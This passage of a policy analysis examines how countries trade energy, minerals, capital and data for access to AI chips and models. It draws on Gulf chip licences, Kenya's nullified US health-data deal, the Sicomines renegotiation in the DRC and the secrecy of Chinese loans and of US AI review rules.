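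Another document, the AI Opportunity Statement, covers access to AI. By the same date, 35 countries had signed it, so at least ten of them must have done so without signing the declaration. Countries evidently did not have to join the supply-chain group to sign up to wider AI access, at least at the level of general statements. The UAE signed the declaration in January 2026 and got its licence-free status six months later, but it had also spent those months as an American ally in a war.

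American officials present minerals and AI as parts of one contest with China. In July 2026 they reported 78 applications to export AI packages alongside more than 28 minerals agreements (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). A government that supplies minerals may well gain goodwill that helps it get a chip licence. But the largest known chip permissions have gone to Gulf states whose main offers are capital and energy. A mining country that signs away its supply in the hope of getting chips would do so without any promise of receiving them.

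### Health data for health funding

The clearest written exchange in any of these agreements is data for health service funding, and the host country gets no AI. Since December 2025 the United States has signed memorandums worth around $20.6 billion with more than 30 countries, 21 of them in Africa, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026). The governments receive five years of funding and commit to provide patient data and pathogen samples for up to 25 years, so they could still owe data two decades after the funding ends.

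Kenya signed the first of these agreements in December 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million to treat and prevent diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. An accompanying data-sharing agreement required the two governments to list Kenyan data systems, the people who could use them and the reports those people could obtain. American funding depended on the data. Kenya was to withhold information about identifiable people "to the maximum extent practical", which left room for exceptions.

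The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, both went to court. COFEK argued that the government had never consulted the public and that the transfers would breach privacy law. It also warned that once the data was abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall it or oversee its use, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The High Court suspended the agreement that December while it considered the case.

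The Court of Appeal later lifted the suspension. African Business dates this to May 2026, while allAfrica's *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026) reports in October that three judges had set aside the December orders. The judges reasoned that stopping the programme would endanger patients who depended on it for treatment. When a government accepts money for an essential service, it can find it very hard to stop providing what it promised in return, even if a court has doubts about the deal.

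On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court nullified the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement with immediate effect. She found that the process leading to them had violated Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. She refused the government's request for a 30-day delay to consult diplomats and legislators, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

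The judge's reasoning could apply well beyond health. She held that the health agreement was binding, though not a treaty, and that the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework* (2026) by KELIN, a Kenyan health-rights organisation. An AI access deal that Kenya signed in the same way would face the same objection. A provider would then have reason to care about public consultation, since building a data centre is risky if a court can cancel the contract after a year.

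The ruling does little to resolve COFEK's fear about recall. The judge objected to how the government had made the agreements, so a new agreement made with proper consultation might allow the same transfers. Nullifying an agreement stops future transfers but doesn't retrieve copies already sent.

Four other countries, Ghana, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, had earlier rejected an agreement or paused talks, citing privacy and sovereignty. Zimbabwe also objected to the terms of the exchange. Nick Mangwana, a senior official in its information ministry, said the country would have supplied data and biological material for years without any guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines, tests or treatments. The United States was not offering its own epidemiological data in return.

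Mangwana's complaint would apply equally to an AI deal in which a country provides records to train a model and then has to buy the model at full price. Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the think tank ODI Global, told African Business that African governments should ask for AI tools, lower prices for using models and help building local expertise. That would essentially be a data-for-AI deal, but no government has signed one of the American health agreements on those terms.

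It is also uncertain how much these agreements have to do with AI. African Business discusses them in the context of America's demand for data to train models. But the Kenyan agreement's stated purpose was to detect and control infectious disease, and the United States had lost a source of information about disease when it left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The agreements are good evidence that governments will sell long-term access to data for short-term funding, but they are not evidence that governments can trade data for chips or models.

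### American packages and Chinese loans

The American AI Exports Program might eventually give countries poorer than the Gulf states access to AI. In April 2026, the Commerce Department invited consortia of companies to put together full-stack packages for the program to support. It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the department named the first 33 packages and began calling the program the American SI Exports Program.

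The 33 consortia are built around 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). American diplomats will offer other governments a menu of the packages. The sellers get priority help from those diplomats, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without assembling a full package.

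A package can be approved without any host country signing anything, and approval does not oblige a company to sell to a particular country or at a particular price. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become a way of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If so, a poor country could learn little from the list of approved packages about its chances of getting access.

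Federal financing could change that. If an American agency lent a foreign government the money for one of these packages, it would be paying American companies to build abroad, much as China Eximbank paid Chinese companies to build in Angola. The agency would then have to find security for a loan spent on chips and services. But a referral for financing does not guarantee a loan, and the programme has not yet announced one to a host country.

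China has made loans of this kind for years, though mostly for more ordinary computing than AI. In 2021, Senegal opened a national data centre near Dakar that it had financed with a Chinese loan and built with Huawei. Kenya also used Chinese credit and Huawei for a data centre at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi. In both cases, as with a road or a dam, the government borrowed the money, a Chinese company did much of the work, and the country got a facility within its borders.

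These data centres store public records and run government services. The two governments did not order them for training large AI models, so they are better evidence of how China finances digital infrastructure than of the terms on which it would supply AI. They also don't show what the host gives besides repayment. Lemma told African Business that Chinese infrastructure projects include monitoring tools and internet equipment that involve an exchange of data. If he is right, a host may be giving up data as well as repaying the loan, without either side having put a price on the data.

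### The deals compared

The table shows the deals as of early December 2026. "Inferred" means that the evidence linking what the host gives to what it gets is timing or officials' remarks.

| Deal | Host gives | Host gets | Does it bind? | Delivered so far | Is the exchange in one text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Land, power, investment in the US, monitoring of chips | Chips and a planned 5 GW campus | The export rule does, until the US changes it; the partnership is a framework | A first batch of chips; buildings for 200 MW | Inferred; an unnamed official linked chips to investment |
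| Saudi Arabia, AI | Land, energy, location | Access to American AI systems and chips | A memorandum, plus export authorisation for up to 35,000 chips | Some chips | Not known; few details are public |
| Saudi Arabia, minerals | Cooperation on mineral supply | American expertise; a planned refinery | A framework | No refinery yet reported | Separate from the AI text; any link is inferred |
| Qatar | Hosting; security conditions; investment under an earlier deal | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for US-run centres | The US has agreed to authorise exports; nobody has to sell | No deliveries yet reported | Link to investment or minerals inferred |
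| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | Cooperation and possible investment | A declaration | Varies by project | No AI access promised for minerals |
| Kenya, health | Health data and $850 million of its own spending | $1.6 billion in health funding, but no AI | The High Court held that it did, then nullified it | Funding and data transfers to date not established | Yes, data for health funding |
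| American AI Exports Program | Depends on each sale | A package of chips, models and services, if it buys one | Approval binds no seller to a host | 33 packages approved | No exchange with a host yet |
| Chinese-financed data centres in Senegal and Kenya | Loan repayments; perhaps data | A data centre on national soil | Yes, as a loan | Senegal's centre opened in 2021 | Yes for the loan; any payment in data is inferred |

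## Who sets the terms: bargaining power before and after signing

Two countries can offer a provider the same land and electricity and get very different amounts of computing in return. Much depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. A government without a second bidder often has to accept a poor offer.

### Splitting what the deal adds

In the standard model of bargaining, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total. Without it, the host would get 10 by selling its spare electricity locally, and the provider would get 40 by building in a neighbouring country. Separately they would have 50, so the deal adds 50 and each side takes 25. The host ends up with 35 and the provider with 65.

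| Case | Host's outside option | Provider's outside option | What the deal adds | Host gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| A rival makes the host an offer | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Neighbouring hosts negotiate jointly | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

If V is the value of the deal, h the host's outside option and p the provider's, the host gets (V + h − p) / 2. A rival offer that raises h from 10 to 30 therefore gives the host 10 more, even if the host never accepts it. Joint negotiation lowers p instead. When neighbouring countries negotiate together, the provider can no longer turn to one of them for a separate deal, so its outside option falls to 10 and the host side gets 50.

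The equal split is an assumption, and a government that needs money before an election or a debt payment may settle for less than half. The host's threat to leave also has to be believable. A host that already expects 35 would lose by accepting a rival's 30, so the provider might ignore that offer. A rival bid probably helps the host most when it exceeds what the host already expects.

### Few lenders, and no sign of open tenders

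Most governments that took resource-backed loans had poor alternatives, because two Chinese state banks did most of the lending. China Development Bank alone lent $82 billion of the $98 billion that Mihalyi and colleagues recorded in Latin America.

The researchers found "no evidence of countries using open and competitive processes" to get these loans. A blog post from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, reported this as the stronger finding that no borrower had compared lenders' terms. Most of the terms are secret, so a finance minister could have asked two banks for quotes without any public record of it, although there were few banks to ask.

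Bundling loans with oil purchases made it even harder for rivals to compete, because a bank that could only lend money would have struggled to match the package. In Chad, the trader Glencore lent to the state oil company and also bought all the oil it sold. In Ghana, China's Unipec got a fifteen-and-a-half-year contract to buy oil on terms that mirrored a China Development Bank loan. Mihalyi and colleagues acknowledge that bundling can help a lender judge the risk and get repaid in an orderly way, but they think borrowers probably did not get the best value.

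When South Sudan suspended its advance oil sales in June 2019, the government complained that it had been agreeing prices with particular companies instead of choosing the highest bidder in an open competition. In the Republic of Congo, the problem was partly corruption. A Swiss court held the trader Gunvor criminally liable for failing to stop its employees and agents from bribing officials to get into the country's oil market. The bargaining model assumes that ministers negotiate in their country's interest. If officials take bribes from one bidder, a competing bidder does little to improve the country's terms.

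None of this measures how much the borrowers lost. Lenders may also have been scarce because the borrowers were risky, in which case a tender would have attracted few bids.

### After the mine is built

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon argued that a host government gains bargaining power over time. Before an investor builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the investor can't move it. The risk has largely passed, local staff have learned the business, and the government can demand more, knowing that the company would rather pay than leave. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

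In the example above, the investor's outside option was 40 before it built the plant. If the plant is worth nothing to the investor elsewhere, that option falls to 0 after construction, and a new equal split would give the host 55 instead of 35. Investors expect this and try to protect themselves in advance, which is one reason Chinese banks wanted their repayment accounts outside the borrowing country.

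The Sicomines deal in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) is a good test of Vernon's idea because it is eighteen years old and the two sides have rewritten it several times. According to *Sicomines Copper-Cobalt Mine* (Zimmerman, 2025), the 2008 agreement promised $9 billion of Chinese credit, with $3 billion for the mine and $6 billion for roads, hospitals and other public works. The DRC's annual budget was then $2.7 billion. Chinese companies took 68% of the joint venture and Congolese state companies took 32%. All profits would go towards the loans before any shareholder received a dividend, and the government guaranteed repayment.

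The first big change came before construction of the mine began. The DRC was seeking debt relief from other creditors, and the IMF objected that a state guarantee on $9 billion could make its debts unsustainable. In October 2009 the parties dropped the second $3 billion for public works and, reportedly, the guarantee on the mine loan. The Chinese companies also agreed to cover the interest on the infrastructure loan if it rose above 4.4%. Vernon's theory doesn't explain these gains, since the investors had invested little by then. The DRC could insist on changes because the original terms would have put its debt relief at risk.

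China Eximbank then asked for more security. It wanted to take over Gécamines' stake in the venture and suggested a mortgage on the Chinese companies' shares. The Congolese authorities refused, and in 2012 the bank stopped lending. The mine's Chinese owners opened talks with China Development Bank and Bank of China, and by July 2013 China Eximbank had returned. Zimmerman does not say that the rival talks brought it back, but the timing fits the model. The owners' approach to competing lenders is also the only one known in this history.

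The DRC's terms got worse after commercial production began in November 2015, although by Vernon's account its bargaining position should have been getting stronger. In July 2017 President Joseph Kabila agreed to an amendment, reportedly without telling the mining ministry, that exempted Sicomines from taxes and customs duties. It also let shareholders take 35% of the profits as dividends, leaving 65% to repay the loans. Because repayment would take longer, the bank had less reason to lend, and funding for public works slowed.

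Most of the investment went to the mine. State auditors found that Sicomines had raised about $4.4 billion in fourteen years and spent $822 million of it on public works, according to AFREWATCH's *Réalisation des infrastructures Sicomines* (2025). They estimated that the finished works were worth only about $400 million. AFREWATCH, a Congolese group critical of the deal, calculated that the programme had repaired 1,132 of the 6,538 kilometres of road planned by 2023. China Eximbank never had the full $3 billion at risk because it had capped the first phase of its infrastructure loan at $1.053 billion, whereas the DRC had handed over the mining rights at the start.

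### The 2024 renegotiation

Kabila's successor, Félix Tshisekedi, ordered a review in 2021, after the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international body that sets disclosure standards for oil and mining, revealed the 2017 amendment. The government published its audit in February 2023. Tshisekedi visited China that May, and EITI's *Sicomines* says the two sides reportedly discussed the project at the highest level. They signed a new amendment on 14 March 2024. The mining licences had been due to expire ten days earlier, so the investors needed the government to renew them while it was asking them for more.

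Under the new terms, Sicomines is to pay $324 million a year from the mine's profits for infrastructure, mostly roads, from 2024 to 2040. The amount depends on the price of copper. Reuters' *Congo's $7bn infrastructure deal with China will depend on copper prices* (2024) quotes the published text. The full amount is due while copper stays above $8,000 a tonne, and Sicomines pays nothing at $5,200 or below. Zimmerman says the payment falls linearly between those prices, so at $6,600 the DRC would get $162 million. If copper reaches $12,000, 30% of the additional profits will go to more infrastructure. The DRC also gets a royalty of 1.2% on sales, but Sicomines remains exempt from tax until 2040.

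The government valued the whole package at $7 billion, up from $3 billion, but those figures overstate the gain. AFREWATCH notes that the total includes works already built. The seventeen annual payments of $324 million add up to $5.5 billion, but they were worth about $2.6 billion in 2024 at a discount rate of 10%, roughly what Angola pays on its bonds. The DRC also owns 32% of Sicomines, the company making the payments. If Sicomines would otherwise have distributed the money as dividends, its Chinese shareholders are giving up about $220 million a year, and the rest comes out of the DRC's own share.

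According to the South China Morning Post, the DRC had originally asked for $17 billion, and there were calls for it to raise its stake to 70%. Its stake stayed at 32%. Christian-Géraud Neema, a Congolese mining analyst, nevertheless called the result "an important political victory" for Tshisekedi. AFREWATCH is less impressed, because China was supposed to lend the money first and recover it from the mine, and now the DRC has to wait for the mine to earn it. But the DRC now receives the money year by year while the investors still need its cooperation, so it is more likely to be paid than under the old promise of a loan.

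Delivery has since improved. The Congolese public works agency, ACGT, says that work under the new terms began late, in August 2024, and that about $1.1 billion was available up to December 2025 (broken down in its *Etat d'avancement des projets du programme sino-congolais*, 2025). It moved about $101 million away from projects in areas affected by insecurity. In January 2026 the IMF reported that contractors had completed 46% of the identified projects, up from less than 10% at the end of 2024. If that share is by value, it represents around $500 million of work in under a year and a half, more than half of what the deal had paid for between 2008 and 2019.

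Sicomines therefore supports a weaker version of Vernon's claim. The immovable mine gave the DRC an advantage, but the government gained nothing from it for more than eight years. It took a new president, a public audit and expiring licences for the government to use that advantage. Even then, the investors kept control of the company and their tax exemption.

The government continued to press its case in March 2026, when it hired a consortium that includes Rothschild & Co, EY and the law firm Mayer Brown to audit the deal. The review covers the mine's finances and the infrastructure commitments from 2008 to 2024, according to Mining Focus Africa's *DRC Launches Audit of $9 Billion Sicomines Mining Project, Appoints Mayer Brown*. EITI expects the loans to be repaid by 2028, after which the two sides are due to renegotiate the shareholding.

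The DRC will enter those talks with better alternatives than it had in 2008. It is preparing a one-stop agency to bring Western capital into its mines as part of a partnership with the United States, according to Reuters' *Congo plans centralised mining investment agency under US deal, sources say* (2026). It also raised $1.25 billion in April 2026 from its first international bond. But Semafor's *DR Congo president warns $8.3B funding backlog undermines credibility* reports that some of the projects the bond was meant to fund were not ready, and an alternative source of money strengthens a government's bargaining position only if the government can spend what it raises.

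### What an AI host holds after construction

Vernon's argument depends on the foreign company having invested its own money in something it cannot move. When an American company finances a data centre abroad, the host country can raise the price of electricity or tighten the rules once it is built. The company will probably accept a lot before it abandons the site, especially if it serves customers across the region from there.

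When the host country pays for the data centre, the chipmaker already has its money, and the host has spent heavily on machines that need spare parts, software and eventually replacement. The bargaining power that Vernon expected governments to gain after construction then goes to the company selling the upgrades.

Even a host whose data centre belongs to a foreign company has to renegotiate quickly. At its 2023 rate of production, Sicomines had copper reserves for about 39 years, so the DRC could wait eight years and still have something valuable to bargain over. A government that waited eight years to reopen a data-centre contract might be negotiating over chips the company would willingly leave behind. Each time the chips need replacing, the company can also choose again where to put the new ones, which restores much of the outside option it gave up by building.

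A state that took over a copper mine could, with difficulty, keep selling copper, whereas a state that took over a data centre running a closed model would have the machines but not the model.

AI companies have reason to make it hard for host countries to leave. Anton Leicht argues in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that developers want deals with governments because their models may become interchangeable, and a country that has bought a whole system is less likely to switch. He describes two ways to keep a country from switching. A contract can require the host to run only the developer's models, or the developer can supply chips that run its own models especially well, so that competitors' models would run slower or cost more on the same hardware. Google can do this with the chips it designs, and OpenAI has been working with the chipmaker Broadcom on chips of its own. The second method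 needs no restrictive clause, so a host could miss it when reading the contract.

But governments also want to be independent of foreign suppliers, and Leicht thinks developers will have to limit the lock-in to win their business. A company without its own chips could even make flexibility its selling point. His argument rests on incentives. He says it is too early to tell where switching costs usually arise, and he has no case of a government that tried to change supplier and failed. Still, his argument gives a host reason to check before signing whether other developers' models would run well on the machines.

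The Gulf states are the main evidence for the opposing view, that hosts have real leverage. AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity and investment, and the Gulf states are among the few that can supply both. Because that supply is ongoing, the UAE can hold back next year's investment or the land for the next phase, whatever happens to the chips it already has. Such leverage is consistent with the UAE's move from a limited licence to needing no licence within eight months, though the war with Iran is another possible explanation.

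A host country can get a better price by asking several American companies for bids, but they all need the American government's permission to export restricted chips. Competing bids from these companies don't change the terms on which the government grants that permission. To get better terms, the host needs a supplier outside American control or something the American government wants.

### Models that anyone can download

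Open-weight models give hosts an alternative source of AI, though not of chips. By late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and only months behind the leading closed models. This gap matters little for translating documents, answering citizens' questions or helping civil servants write software. It matters more for finding flaws in computer systems before attackers do, or for research in which a slightly weaker model fails outright.

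An open-weight alternative could greatly strengthen a ministry's bargaining position. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 to the ministry, and serving the ministry costs the developer almost nothing and takes no capacity from other customers. If neither side had an alternative, they would split the value evenly. But if the ministry could get 80 from an open-weight model, after paying to run it, the closed model would add only 20. They would split that 20 evenly, so the ministry would keep 90 and the developer could charge no more than about 10.

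Chips are different because, when they are scarce, the seller can offer the same chip to another buyer. If that buyer would pay 80 and the host's outside option is worth 10, the host gets only 15 out of 100. A closed model comes closer to this case when computing capacity is scarce, because the developer has to run it on chips that could serve another customer. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a host with an open-weight alternative should expect a better bargain on models than on chips.

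A host can benefit from an open-weight model only if it has general-purpose chips, people who can install and maintain the model, and a contract that allows it to run models from other developers. For a ministry that has spent three years building its services around one company's system, switching may cost more than it saves. Testing an open-weight model is therefore most useful before signing, when the results can still affect the price.

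Nobody has promised that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. If they stopped, the open alternative would fall further behind with each new closed model. A government that needs American chips may also worry that choosing Chinese models will count against it in Washington.

### Which hosts will get good terms

Hosts that can bring their own capital and electricity should keep getting the best terms and improving them after signing. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have something to offer at every stage of expansion. They will do better on price and quantity than on control, because they can't make the most advanced chips and still need American permission to get them. If attacks on data centres continue, companies will ask the Gulf states for more money in return for accepting the risk.

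A mineral exporter with poor credit, such as the DRC, will probably get weak terms at first. Its position may improve later if the other side has invested in a mine, because a working mine can't be moved. It will improve much less if a foreign company has only built a data centre or bought ore on the open market. The country would do best to tie each year's supply of computing to the mine's continued operation, as the 2024 Sicomines terms do for roads.

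Middle-income countries with a large market and capable engineers, but no sovereign wealth fund, should get good prices for model use and poor ones for chips. Leicht warns that they will not be exporters' first choice and advises them to work out precisely what they need, because a developer seeking long-term customers can't work that out for every country. They can strengthen their position cheaply by running some public services on open-weight models from the start.

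The poorest host countries will mostly rent computing, so they will not gain the bargaining power that construction would bring. Their best protection is a short contract that they could manage without if it lapsed. Some also hold data that companies want, and governments have refused American health-data agreements even with funding on offer. A poor country that signs a ten-year deal for one company's models, on hardware designed for those models, is likely to face its worst terms at renewal.

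## What is kept secret, and what secrecy costs

A finance minister negotiating an oil-backed loan would be in a stronger position knowing what other countries had paid, but for most such loans the minister could not find out. Mihalyi and colleagues looked for the main contract behind each of the 52 resource-backed loans they studied and found only one that was public. They could establish the interest rate for 19 of the loans. Governments and lenders rarely published how a loan was secured or when repayments were due, and details often came out only when the borrower had trouble paying.

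Those figures date from 2020, and disclosure has since improved. According to a World Bank blog post, the DRC has published contracts for resource-backed loans involving Chinese companies and a large commodity trader, and governments have begun to report the terms of such loans through EITI. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of 52, so it is hard to say how much has changed.

### What borrowers promise not to reveal

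*How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 contracts, worth $36.6 billion in total, that Chinese state lenders had signed with 24 developing countries since 2000. China Eximbank or China Development Bank (CDB) was the lender in 84 of them. AidData had found the documents in official gazettes, on parliamentary websites and in governments' debt databases. The researchers compared them with 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders. They chose Cameroon because it was the only developing country they knew of that published its project loans from every kind of foreign creditor.

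Some confidentiality is normal in lending. About a third of the commercial banks' contracts with Cameroon had a confidentiality clause, but those clauses mainly bound the lender, which learns private information when it checks a borrower's credit. The Chinese clauses bind the borrower. Under China Eximbank's standard wording, a government must keep all the terms and fees "strictly confidential" and may not disclose them to a third party without the bank's written consent, unless the law requires it. Only two of the 142 comparison contracts, both from France's development agency, had anything similar.

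All the CDB contracts had a confidentiality clause, as did 43% of China Eximbank's. Only one of China Eximbank's 37 contracts from before 2014 had the clause, but every one after 2014 did.

In 2025 AidData published a larger archive of 371 documents from 60 countries. Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues used it in *How China Lends 2.0* to check the earlier results. The confidentiality clause was still in 100% of CDB's contracts, and it was in 82% of those China Eximbank signed between 2015 and 2025. China Eximbank's share was lower partly because none of the loan agreements it signed with Mongolia after 2016 bound Mongolia to secrecy.

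Both samples contain only public contracts, so the clause may be more common in contracts that remain secret. But the clause can't explain all of the secrecy. China Eximbank hardly used it before 2014, yet governments that borrowed against oil and minerals in those years published almost nothing. The World Bank post gives two other reasons. Countries that take these loans tend to report their debts poorly, and the borrower is often a state company that publishes no audited accounts or doesn't report to the national debt office. State companies and similar bodies took about 40% of the loans in the NRGI study.

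The archive also has the fewest documents on the most complicated parts of resource-backed loans. Of its 371 documents, five are escrow account agreements and one is an oil sales contract. The loan agreement gives the interest rate, but these other documents can set how much cash the borrower must leave in the account and what the buyer pays for the oil, so a citizen who read the whole loan agreement might still not know what the loan cost.

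### How a hidden term does harm

Secrecy hurts legislators first. The price of a resource-backed loan is spread across the interest, the price of the oil, the contractor's bill and the cash left idle as security. Angola's $1.5 billion reserve cost it around $150 million a year at bond rates, which the loan's interest rate would not have included. A parliament that sees only the size of the loan and a list of roads cannot judge whether the roads are worth the money.

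There is direct evidence that secrecy obstructs oversight. The Kiel Institute's *How China Collateralizes*, a summary of research on collateral, reports that parliamentary accounts committees and state auditors have struggled to monitor pledged revenue and cash held in China. Any claim that better-informed legislators would have obtained better terms is an inference. Soon after Ecuador signed a multi-billion-dollar oil-backed loan with the China Development Bank, investigative journalists released a video revealing its terms. Gelpern and colleagues report that a public debate followed, but they don't report any change to the loan.

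Secrecy also misleads other creditors. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports and owes its bondholders $3 billion of that. Bondholders who think all the income is available will put the burden at 30%. But if $4 billion has to pass through a Chinese bank's account first, and none of it comes back that year, the burden is 50% of the remaining $6 billion. A creditor who doesn't know about the account may lend too much. One who suspects that such accounts exist, but can't tell which countries have them, may charge every country more.

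Zambia is the clearest case of harm from secrecy. Its bondholders refused to continue debt talks in 2021 because, they said, they knew too little about what the country owed China. In Economic Policy's *Beijing’s Secretive International Lending Programme*, Brad Parks, who runs AidData, describes a wider reluctance among non-Chinese creditors. The complaint also helped the bondholders bargain, so they may have overstated how much the missing information mattered. But outsiders did know little about China's lending. AidData's *Chasing China* puts the worldwide portfolio at $2.1 trillion, two to four times earlier published estimates. The claim that secrecy raises borrowers' interest rates has weaker support, since Gelpern and colleagues suggest it as a possibility but didn't measure it.

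Secret terms can also outlast the government that accepted them. The best example is the 2017 Sicomines amendment, whose tax exemption was more than three years old when the next government ordered a review. It is unclear how much the new ministers had known, and one case cannot show how often this happens. Disclosure seems to have helped, because the audit and the 2024 renegotiation came after EITI revealed the amendment.

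The argument about bribery has the least evidence. A company that pays a bribe has to recover the money, perhaps through an inflated construction bill or a cheap mining licence. An auditor could notice by comparing the price with those in similar deals, but that is difficult when those deals are secret too. EITI's *The Critical Minerals Rush* (2023) warns that contracts negotiated in a hurry are open to corruption, but it doesn't measure the effect. The Gunvor case in the Republic of Congo doesn't prove that publishing the contract would have exposed the bribery, because the contract wouldn't have mentioned the bribe.

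### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Lenders have a good case for confidentiality while they are negotiating. A rival could use a leaked offer, and a bank's cost of funds may be sensitive in financial markets. The model contract of the Loan Market Association, a London trade body, requires borrowers to keep little private beyond those funding costs.

This reasoning doesn't justify keeping the price secret for the life of the loan. Only one of CDB's separate confidentiality letters is public. It bound both sides and was set to expire six months after signing or, if talks broke down, a year after they ended. China Eximbank's standard confidentiality clause has no end date.

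Lenders also use secrecy to protect their reputations, which does not benefit borrowers. After the video came out in Ecuador, the head of CDB's office there wrote to the finance ministry, calling for a leak investigation, demanding that the ministry limit the damage to the bank, and hinting that future loans were at stake. Gelpern and colleagues found no case of a lender going to court over a confidentiality clause, so the threat of losing the next loan probably matters more than that of a lawsuit.

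In 2011 the Chinese government rejected a call to follow rich countries' disclosure standards, arguing that they applied to cooperation between rich and poor countries, not among developing ones. That may justify China's not reporting to a group of rich governments, but it doesn't justify keeping Ecuadorians from knowing what Ecuador owes.

A borrower's best argument for secrecy is that it can secure a lower interest rate. A lender may refuse one borrower a low rate if it would then have to offer the same rate to every customer. The known rates give this argument little support. Resource-backed loans in Africa carried somewhat higher interest than comparable unsecured ones, and according to the World Bank post, Chad was still paying more than 8% on a fully secured loan from Glencore after renegotiating it in 2015. Some loans with undisclosed rates could still include discounts. Ministers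 also have less respectable motives for secrecy, such as avoiding an argument about the price of a road before an election, or hiding from other lenders how much oil they have already pledged.

Mongolia borrowed from China Eximbank without promising secrecy, so the bank does not always require a confidentiality clause. A poorer or more desperate country might find the clause harder to refuse.

### What outsiders can read of the AI deals

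Nobody seems to have counted how many AI access deals are public, as NRGI did for loans. The nearest figures are for the minerals agreements that the United States has been signing over the same period. Public Citizen (2026), an American advocacy group that is suing the State Department for the texts, says the department announced 38 of these agreements in February 2026 as complete or nearly so, without naming most of the partner countries. The group's witness told a congressional committee in September that fewer than half of the announced memorandums were fully public and that the US government had released only two (St. Louis (2026), in *Written Testimony of Melinda St. Louis*).

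Public Citizen, a critic of these deals, counts only two texts released by Washington. If that count is right, the other public texts most likely came from the partner governments. A host country may therefore be able to publish an agreement even when the United States prefers not to.

Publishing the memorandum for an AI deal would not reveal the prices, because those go into contracts between companies. A public loan agreement could also leave out the price of the oil. The table shows which terms of an AI deal outsiders can see. The middle column is an inference from who signs the contracts.

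| Term | Who probably knows it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Price of chips or computing | The seller and the buyer, often a state-backed company | Chip numbers for the Gulf deals, but no unit prices in the announcements |
| Electricity tariff | The utility, the data centre's owner and perhaps a regulator | Planned capacity in megawatts |
| Who uses the chips | The operator and, for G42, American officials | Some of the main partners |
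| Use of national data | The ministries and companies that sign | Some wording from Kenya's health agreement, which supplied no AI |
| Security conditions on exports | The US Commerce Department and the licence holder | A short description |

A host that provides cheap power in exchange for AI is giving a subsidy equal to the difference between what the data centre pays for electricity and what another customer would have paid. For a 100-megawatt data centre running all year, a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $17.5 million. Because the discount never appears as spending, ministers don't have to ask parliament for the money.

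AI deals may be more open than the loans in one respect, because many of the American sellers are listed companies that report to shareholders, and the Commerce Department has announced the largest chip permissions itself. But loans can come to light when a government can't repay its debts, because the IMF and other creditors ask for a list of what it owes. A government that simply rents computing capacity faces no such request when it stops. It loses the service, and the price may never become public.

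### The unpublished American rules

Governments that signed secret oil-backed loans had copies of the contracts, but a government that buys access to a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) may depend on American rules it has never been allowed to read.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models before their release. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which customers get these models, and that this affects governments abroad. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing to obtain the framework's text. Without that text, others can't check Allen's account. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists unanswered questions, including who has access to the framework and whether it prevents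 companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The large AI companies have read the review framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A foreign ministry may therefore be negotiating with a company that knows rules the ministry does not. Washington may have briefed some allies privately, but there is no public record of it.

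Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

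On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal documents. The framework was still secret on 6 November, and no later release is known.

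National security could justify withholding part of it. A description of how officials test a model for dangerous abilities might help a developer or an attacker get around the tests. The framework's legal basis, which Protect Democracy also asked for, and any conditions that foreign customers have to meet seem less useful to an attacker. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

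The harm to host countries is so far an inference, but a straightforward one. A ministry deciding whether to pay for five years of access to a model needs to know what could interrupt that access. If it can't read the rules, it can't price that risk sensibly or tell whether it is being treated worse than its neighbours.

### How much the next AI deals will disclose

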